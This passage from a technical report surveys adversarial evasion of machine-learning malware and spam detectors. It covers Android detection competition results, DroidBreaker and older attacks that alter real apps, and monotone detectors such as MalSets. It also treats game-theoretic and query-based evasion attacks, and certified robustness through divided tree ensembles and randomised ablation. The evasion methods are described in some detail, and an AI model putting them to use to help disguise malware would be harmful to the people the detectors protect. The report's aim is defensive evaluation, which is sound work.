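Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also argue that the sequence works because its networks represent apps in different ways. The network whose scores were least correlated with the ordinary network's gave the best sequence at k = 25. However, there were only four pairings with the ordinary network, and the two networks that differed most from it were also the most robust on their own. The researchers list a related limitation: the differences were a by-product of training, and they did not measure or optimise them directly.

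### Do results for vectors carry over to apps?

In Track 2, the attacker modifies the apps themselves, again changing at most 100 features. The attacker knows neither the detector nor its features, and can use only alterations already checked to confirm that the app can still be built. DeepTrust was not an official entrant in this track, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested it under the same rules.

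| Detector | No attack | Vectors changed, k = 100 | Apps changed, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The same detectors come first and last in both tracks, but C-PCT goes from fourth to second. The detection rates carry over less well than the order. DeepTrust lost only 8 of its 979 detections when the apps changed, compared with 730 when the vectors changed. (Its 77.7% is about 2.2 times C-PCT's rate, a gain of 117%. The introduction to *DeepTrust* mistakenly gives 217%.)

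The attacker in Track 2 also knows less, so these gaps don't necessarily mean that real apps are hard to disguise. Scano and colleagues, several of whom helped run the competition, separated the two effects by attacking real apps with full knowledge of the detector. They used 100 malicious apps from 2018 and versions of Drebin and SecSVM with 10,000 features. The table gives the average number of features changed per successful evasion.

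| Attack | Drebin | SecSVM |
|---|---|---|
| On vectors only | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| DroidBreaker, on apps | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on apps, as planned | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on apps, after side effects | 20.7 | 26.6 |

For DroidBreaker, the vector test predicted the minimum number of changes almost perfectly. The older attack needed about 21 times as many changes as the vector test against Drebin and 4 times as many against SecSVM, because each piece of code it added brought other features with it. A tester who used only the older attack would have thought both detectors were much harder to evade than they were.

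An altered app also has to keep working. Scano and colleagues ran original and altered apps on a phone for four minutes each and compared their behavior. Of 50 apps altered by DroidBreaker, 46 behaved as before. Two of the remaining four also failed when a standard tool unpacked and rebuilt them without changes, and the phone's monitoring software could not fully trace the other two.

The older attack did much worse. Its original code produced only 4 altered apps out of 100 for Drebin and none for SecSVM. After one repair, all 100 could be installed, but none of the 50 tested ran. After a second repair, all 50 ran, but only 32 behaved as before (38 according to the article's text). Checking that an altered app installs is therefore a poor test of whether the attack succeeded.

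DroidBreaker's results suggest that Track 2 understates what a skilled attacker can do to Drebin and SecSVM. Scano and colleagues did not attack DeepTrust, so these tests don't show how much of its 77.7% it would keep against an attacker with full knowledge.

#### Training on changed vectors

A detector trained on changed vectors may not resist changed objects. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) found that, for PDF malware, such training worked for detectors that look at a file's content but not for those that look at its structure. The structure-based detectors became robust once the training left "conserved" features unchanged, which are features that malicious files need in order to work. The original training had apparently prepared these detectors for attacks that no real file could carry out.

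*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) found that training on changed vectors did not make detectors highly robust to attacks on real Android apps. Training on altered apps helped against similar attacks, but not always against different ones. In the PDF experiments, by contrast, detectors trained on changed vectors with the conserved features held fixed also resisted several other attacks on real files.

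A vector test is therefore a good guide to real attacks when it allows the same changes that an attacker can make to the object and its search is strong enough to find the most damaging ones. The two tracks differ in both respects, so a detector's score in one is only a rough guide to its score in the other.

### Detectors that additions cannot fool

If attackers can mostly only add features, a designer can try to make additions useless by building a monotone detector, one whose score never falls when a feature is added. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) defines a detector as robust if, whenever it labels a program malicious, it also labels malicious every version of that program that an attacker can make by the permitted changes. A monotone detector meets this definition for additions, because a score at or above the threshold cannot fall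 below it when features are added.

For a linear detector, the designer only has to rule out negative weights, but then legitimate features can no longer lower an app's score. Filter B from the beginning of the report gives an email with "cheap" and "meeting" a score of 1.2 − 1.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and lets it through. With every negative weight set to zero, the score is 0.7, and the filter blocks the email. Raising the threshold enough to let this email through would also let through the spam email with "cheap" and "regards", which now has the same score.

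#### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce this cost with a detector called MalSets. It works in three steps:

1. A general text encoder turns each of the app's feature strings into a list of numbers, and a small neural network turns that list into 200 non-negative numbers. This also works for strings that did not exist at training time, which a detector with a fixed vocabulary ignores.
2. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest number that any of the app's features produced.
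3. It multiplies each of these maxima by a weight that cannot be negative and adds up the results.

Adding a feature leaves the existing features' numbers unchanged, so a maximum can't fall. Because no weight is negative, the score can't fall either.

The last step is essential. Suppose there are only two positions, with maxima of 0.9 and 0.4, and the attacker adds a feature that raises the second to 0.7. If the score is 2 × the first maximum − 3 × the second, it falls from 0.6 to −0.3 and the app evades detection. If the second weight were +1 instead, the same change would raise the score by 0.3.

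Herzog and colleagues compared MalSets with other detectors in the time-ordered tests described earlier, with monthly updates. Five simulated attackers could add at most 100 pieces of harmless code to each app. The weakest picked pieces at random without knowing the detector's features, and the strongest had full knowledge of the detector. The attacks used stored records of how each piece changes an app's features, so nobody had to rebuild the apps.

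Even random additions got an average of 62% of the detected malware past the non-monotone detectors, and the strongest attack got 96% through. No attack got any malware past a monotone detector. The table compares the F1 scores, without an attack, of each monotone detector and its closest unconstrained counterpart.

| Monotone detector | F1 | Unconstrained counterpart | F1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
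| Drebin+ (linear) | 23.6% | Drebin | 30.5% | 23% |
| MonoGBT (boosted trees) | 23.9% | LightGBM | 38.1% | 37% |
| DeepDrebin+ (neural network) | 13.1% | DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 65% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | same design with a free last step | 48.1% | 20% |

Constraining only part of an ordinary network does not make it secure. When Herzog and colleagues ruled out negative weights only in DeepDrebin's last layer, its F1 score fell to 17.5%, but the strongest attack still succeeded every time because added features could cancel evidence of malware in the earlier layers.

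The size of the vocabulary partly explains why monotone detectors are less accurate. If a legitimate app has all the features of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give it at least as high a score, so it can't catch the malware without also flagging the legitimate app. This seems to apply to 32% of the malware with a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, but to only 3% when the detector can read every string.

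#### What a flat curve means

If attackers can only add features, every malicious sample that a monotone detector catches has an infinite minimum evasion count. The degradation curve therefore stays flat at the ordinary detection rate for every attack budget. Because the design guarantees this result, running the attack only checks that the programmers implemented the design correctly.

A flat curve alone is weak evidence that a detector is good, because a detector that flags every app or no apps also has one. DeepDrebin+ can't be evaded by adding features, but its F1 score of 13.1% is too low for it to be of much use. When the curves are flat, the designer should compare the detectors' detection rates on unmodified malware at the same false positive rate.

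Whether MalSets is worth using depends on how many attackers adapt and whether the detector learns from them. Without attacks, it scores 9.7 points lower than its unconstrained version. When the strongest attacker changes all the malware and none of the changed apps enter the training data, the unconstrained version falls to 2.3%, while MalSets stays at 38.4%. But when analysts label some of the changed apps and the detector learns from them, the unconstrained version recovers to 36.7%, close enough to MalSets that the difference could be due to random variation in training. If the attacker also tries to keep the changed apps away from the analysts, the unconstrained version falls to 30.3%.

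The line is flat only when the attacker adds features. An attacker can lower the score by hiding a feature that MalSets relies on, and Herzog and colleagues do not test such changes. They claim that MalSets is robust to the removal of features typical of legitimate apps, but monotonicity does not guarantee this, since removing any feature can lower a monotone score but never raise it. DroidBreaker both adds and disguises features, and Track 1 of the competition allows some removals, so a monotone detector could still detect less malware in either test. Herzog and colleagues name another remaining weakness, which is that an attacker could contaminate the training data by putting features typical of malware into legitimate apps.

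## What measurement on data can show, and what models and proofs add

Biggio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2014 article that the results of a simulated attack depend on the data. The alternative is to derive a classifier's performance from a mathematical model, but this requires a full description of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very difficult to write for a real application.

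A measured curve depends on which samples happen to be in the test set, and the resulting sampling error shrinks as the test set grows. The curve also depends on where and when the samples were collected. The 2014 spam curves describe the mail that one server received between April and July 2007. A million more emails from that server and those months would only make the curves more precise for that mail. Samples from other servers and later years would show how much the curve varies, but they can't include spam that hasn't been sent yet.

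Unless the search is exact, the curve also depends on which attacks the tester tried, and a larger test set doesn't change that. Suppose an attack finds only half of the evasions that exist at k = 10. It will still find about half on ten times as many samples, so the tester gets a more precise estimate of a detection rate that is too high. Only a better search, or a proof that no search could succeed, removes this error.

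### A curve without an attack

Suppose a filter's scores for malicious samples follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold is zero, and every change lowers the score by 1. After k changes the mean is 6 − k and the spread is the same, so

detection rate at budget k = Φ((6 − k)/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The tester gets the whole curve from the mean and standard deviation of the ordinary scores, without running an attack. The formula also makes some relationships obvious. Half of the samples get through when k equals the mean score, whatever the standard deviation, and lowering the threshold by 1 always costs the attacker exactly one more change.

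The table compares this model with two variations on it.

| Detection rate | k = 0 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, equal changes | 99.9% | 84% | 50% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Normal scores, unequal changes | 99.9% | 38% | 23% | 16% | 12% |
| Heavy-tailed scores, equal changes | 99.3% | 91% | 50% | 9% | 0.7% |

In the second row, the eight most effective changes lower the score by 3, 2, 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and any others lower it by 0.1 each. The first eight still average 1, so the rows agree at k = 8. At k = 4, however, a tester who assumed equal changes would predict more than twice the true detection rate.

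The third row keeps the mean and standard deviation but uses a distribution with more extreme scores (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). An attacker then needs 18 changes instead of 13 to get 99.9% of samples through. The tail is also the hardest part of the distribution to check. Among 205 unaltered malicious samples, the filter would miss an average of 0.3 under the normal model and 1.4 under the Student's t model, so a tester who saw one miss would learn little about which model is right.

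The tester could correct the formula by measuring how far each change lowers the scores of real samples, but that amounts to running the attack.

### A game between spammer and filter

Most of the analytical work focuses on modelling the attacker. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spam filtering as a game in which both sides have gains and losses. In their experiments, the spammer gains 20 for every spam email that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses 1 for every word added. The filter gains 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam email it misses, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate email it blocks.

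Game theory would normally look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues show that one always exists in a simple version of the game, but finding it requires the probability of every possible email. In general, the best known algorithms take time that is triply exponential in the number of features. They therefore let each side move in turn:

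1. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier, trains on unaltered mail.
2. The spammer, who knows everything about the filter, makes the cheapest change that gets each email through, provided that it costs less than the gain.
3. A new filter, which has the spammer's costs and gains, corrects for those changes.

For an email x′, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam emails that the spammer would have turned into exactly x′:

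P(x′ after the attack | malicious) = sum of P(x | malicious) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

An email with just enough innocent words to get through is therefore suspicious. The table gives the number of spam emails missed, out of 481, when blocking a legitimate email carries a penalty of 10. Without an attack, the ordinary filter missed 94.

| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter | New filter |
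|---|---|---|
| Adding words, at the same cost each | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, at a cost that depends on length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter undoes nearly all the damage from added words, but only if the spammer adds no more words than needed, as the model assumes. If the spammer adds enough extra innocent words that the email would still get through with any one of them removed, the email doesn't fit that assumption, so the new filter applies no correction and lets it through.

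Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep taking turns, and the results never settled. Innocent words that the spammer used heavily in one round counted as signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and then they looked innocent again. In a different test, both filters were trained on mail from a linguistics mailing list and did only slightly worse on another collection than filters trained on that collection. This is some evidence that performance depends little on the source of the training data, though it comes from a single pair of collections.

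Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, used the same model to study whether adding detectors to a spam filter makes it harder to evade. They assumed that lowering the total score by one point always costs the spammer 1. With a threshold of 5, an email that scores 8 costs 3 to disguise. If new detectors raise its score to 11, the cost rises to 6, and a spammer who gains only 5 from getting through gives up. The conclusion that new detectors help follows almost directly from the assumption that they raise the scores of spam. Biggio and colleagues describe the gains they chose for the spammer as somewhat arbitrary.

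In their 2010 article, Biggio and colleagues say that their earlier studies with Dalvi's model, one on adding classifiers and one on randomising them, gave no clear-cut conclusions because the model's assumptions are unrealistic. For the new article, they measured evasion on real email. Other researchers continued to use game theory. For example, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models an attacker who has to balance avoiding detection against how much the attack achieves.

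### What an attacker can learn from queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker can only send test emails and see which ones the filter blocks. They also assume nothing about how emails are distributed, so their main result doesn't depend on any data set.

The result concerns linear filters with yes-or-no features, where every change costs the same. The attacker starts with the spam email to be disguised and any legitimate email that gets through, and treats the second as a heavily altered version of the first. The attack then reduces the number of alterations:

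1. Undo each alteration in turn, and keep it undone if the email still gets through.
2. Try replacing each pair of remaining alterations with a single new one.
3. Repeat until neither step helps.

Lowd and Meek prove that the final email has at most twice as many alterations as the best possible one, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the final email had more than twice as many, some alteration in the best email would lower the score as much as some pair of alterations in the final email combined. Step 2 would then have replaced the pair with that one alteration.

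The theorem implies that if a worst-case attacker gets a sample through with m changes, an attacker with enough queries needs at most 2m. On a degradation curve, the detection rate against the query attacker at a budget of 2k is therefore no higher than the worst-case rate at k. For the eight-word filter, whose worst-case detection rate is 0% at k = 3, a query attacker gets every message through with at most six changes. Keeping a linear filter's weights secret at most doubles the number of changes an attacker with enough queries needs, so assuming full knowledge is less extreme than it looks.

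In tests on filters trained with Hotmail messages, the attack usually did better than the theorem guarantees. Its median result was 11% to 17% above the smallest possible number of changes, and its worst was 50% above. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. In 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the other filter, the attack could not start because swapping words in the body of the two emails never revealed a word that changed the filter's decision.

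The proof assumes that the attacker can query the filter without penalty and knows the features, and that the filter doesn't change during the attack. Lowd and Meek leave open how well the attack would work against a frequently retrained filter. The theorem also gives only the ratio between two counts, so finding out whether an attacker needs 2 changes or 200 requires a trained filter and real emails.

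### Costs and bounds for intrusion detectors

Detection rates alone don't settle which detector to buy, since false alarms and missed intrusions have different costs. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, combine them into an expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is

expected cost per event = (1 − p) × FP × cost of a false alarm + p × (1 − TP) × cost of a missed intrusion

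where p is the share of events that are intrusions, FP is the false positive rate and TP is the detection rate. Cárdenas and colleagues want to rank detectors by how they do against the worst attacks, and the ranking can differ from the ordinary one. In the invented example below, one event in 1,000 is an intrusion, a false alarm costs 1, a missed intrusion costs 1,000, and both detectors have a false positive rate of 1%.

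| | Detection, no attack | Detection, worst attack | Cost per 1,000 events, no attack | Cost per 1,000 events, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 90% | 20% | 110 | 810 |
| Detector 2 | 80% | 60% | 210 | 410 |

Detector 2 is cheaper when more than 20% of intruders disguise their traffic. A buyer may find it easier to judge whether the real share is above 20% than to estimate it exactly.

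Both p and the costs are uncertain and can change while the detector is running, so Cárdenas and colleagues plot the results for a wide range of values. Their framework also needs detection rates and false positive rates. Their example takes these from a 1998 test of intrusion detectors, so the analysis still depends on measurements.

In *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, Laskov and Kloft (2009) specify the learning system and the attacker's constraints, compute the best attack, and prove an upper bound on the damage it can do. They apply this method to a detector that learns a centre of normal traffic and flags anything too far from it. Their experiments confirmed that the bounds were tight.

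A simplified version shows where such a bound comes from. Suppose the detector flags packets more than a distance r from its centre, and each new packet x moves the centre c by (x − c)/n. An attack packet that the detector accepts moves the centre by at most r/n. If ordinary packets average out at zero, each pulls the centre back by c/n on average. When the attacker sends a share ν of the traffic, the two effects balance at

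c = r × ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who sends 10% of the packets can therefore shift the centre by only 0.11r on average, however long the attack lasts. At 50% the limit is r, and an attacker who sends all the traffic can move the centre anywhere. These limits assume that the detector learns from every ordinary packet, including any it flags. The bound covers contaminated training data, which a curve over k does not measure, but it applies to only one kind of detector.

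### A limit that holds for every classifier

A mathematical model can also establish a limit on classifiers that nobody has built yet, which no experiment can do. Suppose samples have 10,000 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in malicious samples and −0.03 in legitimate ones. A single feature is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but the sum of all the features separates them well. The sum averages 300 for malicious samples and −300 for legitimate ones, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that labels a sample malicious when its sum is zero or more detects 99.9% of malicious samples.

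If the attacker can set a feature to any value, one change defeats this classifier, because a value of −1,000 outweighs all the other features. Classifying by the number of positive features prevents this, since each change can lower the count by only 1. The count averages 5,120 for malicious samples and 4,880 for legitimate ones, with a standard deviation of 50. With a threshold of 5,000, the detection rate without an attack is 99.2%, less than one percentage point below the original classifier's. It falls to 92% at k = 50, 65% at k = 100 and 5% at k = 200.

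A cleverer classifier might do better still, but there is a limit. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probability densities of a feature's value x in malicious and legitimate samples. The attacker goes through the features one by one. If q(x) is at least as large as p(x), the value stays. Otherwise the attacker replaces it with probability 1 − q(x)/p(x), and draws the new value from the range where malicious samples have too few, in proportion to q − p. Each feature then has exactly the same distribution as in legitimate samples. The probability that the attacker has to change a given feature is

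2Φ(0.03) − 1 = 2.4%

The attack makes 239 changes per sample on average, and almost never more than 300. After these changes, the attack samples are statistically identical to legitimate ones, so any classifier catches them only as often as it wrongly flags legitimate samples.

If ordinary detection stays the same, the number of changes an attacker needs grows with the square root of the number of features. For example, with four times as many features, each half as informative, the attacker needs only twice as many changes.

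Features in real data depend on one another, so an attacker who changed them independently could produce combinations that never occur in legitimate samples, and a classifier could check for those. The attacker may also be unable to set features freely. The figure of 239 applies to this model, and a real detector could be easier or harder to evade.

### Certificates for a limited number of changes

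A certificate applies to a real classifier and a particular sample. Exact search can provide one for an ensemble of trees, though it can take a very long time. A monotone detector provides one by design against attacks that add features.

Designers can also obtain certificates by limiting how much of the sample each part of a classifier sees.

#### Ensembles that divide up the features

In the master's thesis *Robust Tree Ensemble against Adversarial Examples*, Marcuzzi (2019) randomly divides the features into equal parts and trains each decision tree on a different part. The trees classify by majority vote. Because each feature belongs to only one part, changing k features can affect at most k trees, which is always a minority when there are 2k + 1 trees.

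The trees that an attack leaves untouched must still supply a majority of correct votes. With seven trees, the ensemble labels a sample malicious if at least four vote malicious. If all seven do, the attacker must change four votes to change the label, so the sample has a certificate for k = 3. With six malicious votes the certificate covers k = 2, with five it covers k = 1, and with four it covers no changes.

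Suppose that of 100 malicious samples, 40 get seven malicious votes, 25 get six, 15 get five, 10 get four and the rest get fewer. The table compares the certified detection rates with invented results from a simulated attack.

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection under the simulated attack | 90% | 84% | 75% | 62% | 50% |
| Certified detection | 90% | 80% | 65% | 40% | 0% |

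The true worst-case detection rate lies between the two rows, because an inexact attack can only overestimate it and a certificate can only underestimate it. At k = 1, the tester knows the rate to within four percentage points. At k = 4, the certificate gives no useful lower bound, because the attacker could affect four trees.

Counting votes is pessimistic because it assumes that one change is enough to flip any tree. The tester can get a tighter bound by computing each tree's minimum evasion count, which is easy for a single tree. The tester counts the changes needed to reach each leaf with a legitimate label and takes the smallest number. Since the trees share no features, the counts for the flipped trees add up. If all seven trees vote malicious and their counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, the attacker needs at least 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 changes to flip four of them. The certificate then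 covers k = 5 instead of k = 3.

In their 2009 chapter, Biggio and colleagues also consider dividing up the features, but with a stricter rule under which a sample is classified as malicious if any one member flags it. The attacker then has to change the decisions of all seven members, which takes 15 changes in the same example. Biggio and colleagues point out that this rule also wrongly flags more legitimate samples. If each member independently flagged 1% of legitimate samples, the ensemble would flag 6.8%, while a majority vote would flag almost none.

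Marcuzzi compared the divided forest with an ordinary random forest and with the random subspace method, in which members can share features. The table shows how much more accurate the divided forest was under attack.

| Data set | Features changed | Lead over random forest | Lead over random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 | 25.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Spam | 2 | 59.1 points | 8.1 points |
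| Wine | 2 | 60.7 points | 9.9 points |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 7.2 points | 2.1 points |

Marcuzzi also proposes two quick ways to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy. With one feature changed, both minimums were within 2% of the true accuracy under attack on the wine and cancer data, and within 8% on the spam data. If the true accuracy were 80%, an 8% gap would put the guaranteed minimum at about 74%.

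Larger budgets are a problem for this design. To keep an attacker who can make 100 changes, as in the Android competition, from affecting a majority of the trees, a designer would need to split the features into 201 parts. An app with about 200 features would have about one in each part, so most trees would have almost no information for classifying it.

#### Hiding features at random

Randomised ablation works with any type of classifier, including a neural network. The designer trains the classifier on samples in which most features are hidden, using a special value to distinguish hidden features from absent ones. To classify a new sample, the system makes many copies, each showing a different random selection of features, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions for them.

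A copy that happens to hide every changed feature looks the same as it did before the attack, so its vote can't change. If the system shows m of n features, the share of selections that include at least one of the k changed features is

Δ = 1 − C(n − k, m)/C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m features from n. The attack can lower the malicious share of the vote by at most Δ. If that share was above 50% + Δ, the sample has a certificate for k.

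With 10,000 features, of which each copy shows 100, Δ is 9.6% at k = 10 and 39.6% at k = 50. The malicious share of the vote must therefore exceed 59.6% or 89.6%, respectively, for a certificate. At k = 69, Δ passes 50%, and even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. Showing fewer features would allow certificates at larger k, but it would give the classifier less information, which is a particular drawback for sparse data. If an email contains 200 of the 10,000 words, each copy shows only about two of them.

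There are too many possible selections to try them all, so the system estimates the vote from a random sample. The certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, whereas the vote count in a divided forest is certain.

#### Data and permitted changes

A certificate holds regardless of which attacks the tester tried, but the share of samples that have one is still a measurement. If 65 of 100 malicious samples have a certificate for k = 2, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and the share may be quite different for next year's malware.

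The proof also covers only the changes that the designer counted. In the Android tests, adding one piece of code could switch on many features. If those features belong to different parts of a divided forest, one addition can affect every tree, and a certificate for k = 3 does not protect against it. A designer who knows which features tend to change together can put them in the same part, so that one addition affects only one vote.
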